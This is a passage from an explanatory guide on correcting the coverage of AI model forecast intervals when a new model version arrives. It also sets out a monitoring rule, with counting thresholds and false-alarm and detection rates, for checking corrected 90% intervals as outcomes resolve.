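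A new version of the model may lean differently. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so an old correction could make a new model's intervals too wide. Testing the new version on old questions is risky because it may have learned the outcomes in training. It is safer to give both versions the same 50 unresolved questions. If the new version's upper bounds are typically 10% higher, the evaluator can reduce the upward adjustment by about that much until enough outcomes are known.

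### A monitoring rule

An evaluator should keep checking the corrected forecasts as their outcomes become known. For 90% intervals, this is a reasonable rule:

- After every 100 newly resolved questions, count the outcomes above the upper bound, below the lower bound and above the median. The expected counts are 5, 5 and 50.
- Investigate if 13 or more outcomes are above the upper bound, if 13 or more are below the lower bound, or if 65 or more are on one side of the median.
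- Check for unit mistakes and for a single event behind many of the misses. If neither explains the result, recalculate the adjustments from the most recent 100 or more questions.
- Start a new count whenever the model, the prompt or the search tool changes.

If the corrections came from 99 past questions and nothing has changed, the two checks on the bounds together give a false alarm about 4% of the time, and so does the check on the median. These rates apply only if the questions are independent, and shocks that affect several questions at once would raise them.

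The rule detects large changes much better than small ones. With 100 questions, if the share of outcomes above the upper bound rises from 5% to 15%, the check on that bound has about a 75% chance of triggering an investigation. If the share rises only to 10%, the chance is about 20%. The check on the median is more sensitive to a shift of the whole forecast. If 70% of outcomes fall on one side of the median, the chance of detection is about 88%.
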